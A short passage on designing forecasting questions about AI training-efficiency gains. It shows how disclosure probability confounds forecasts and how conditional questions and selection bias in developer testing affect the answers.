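Two people can give the same forecast while disagreeing about how likely a gain is and how likely it is to be disclosed. One may think a gain has a 60% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being disclosed if it does, while the other puts these chances at 10% and 60%. Leaving false proofs aside, both should answer 6%, though only the first expects training to need much less compute.

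A question writer can separate these beliefs by asking whether a developer will publish evidence of a stated kind by a certain date and, as a second question, what gain an independent test will find. The second question is void if no test takes place. Developers are more likely to allow a test when they expect to do well, so forecasts of a tenfold gain on the second question will probably be higher than the chance of such a gain among all developers.
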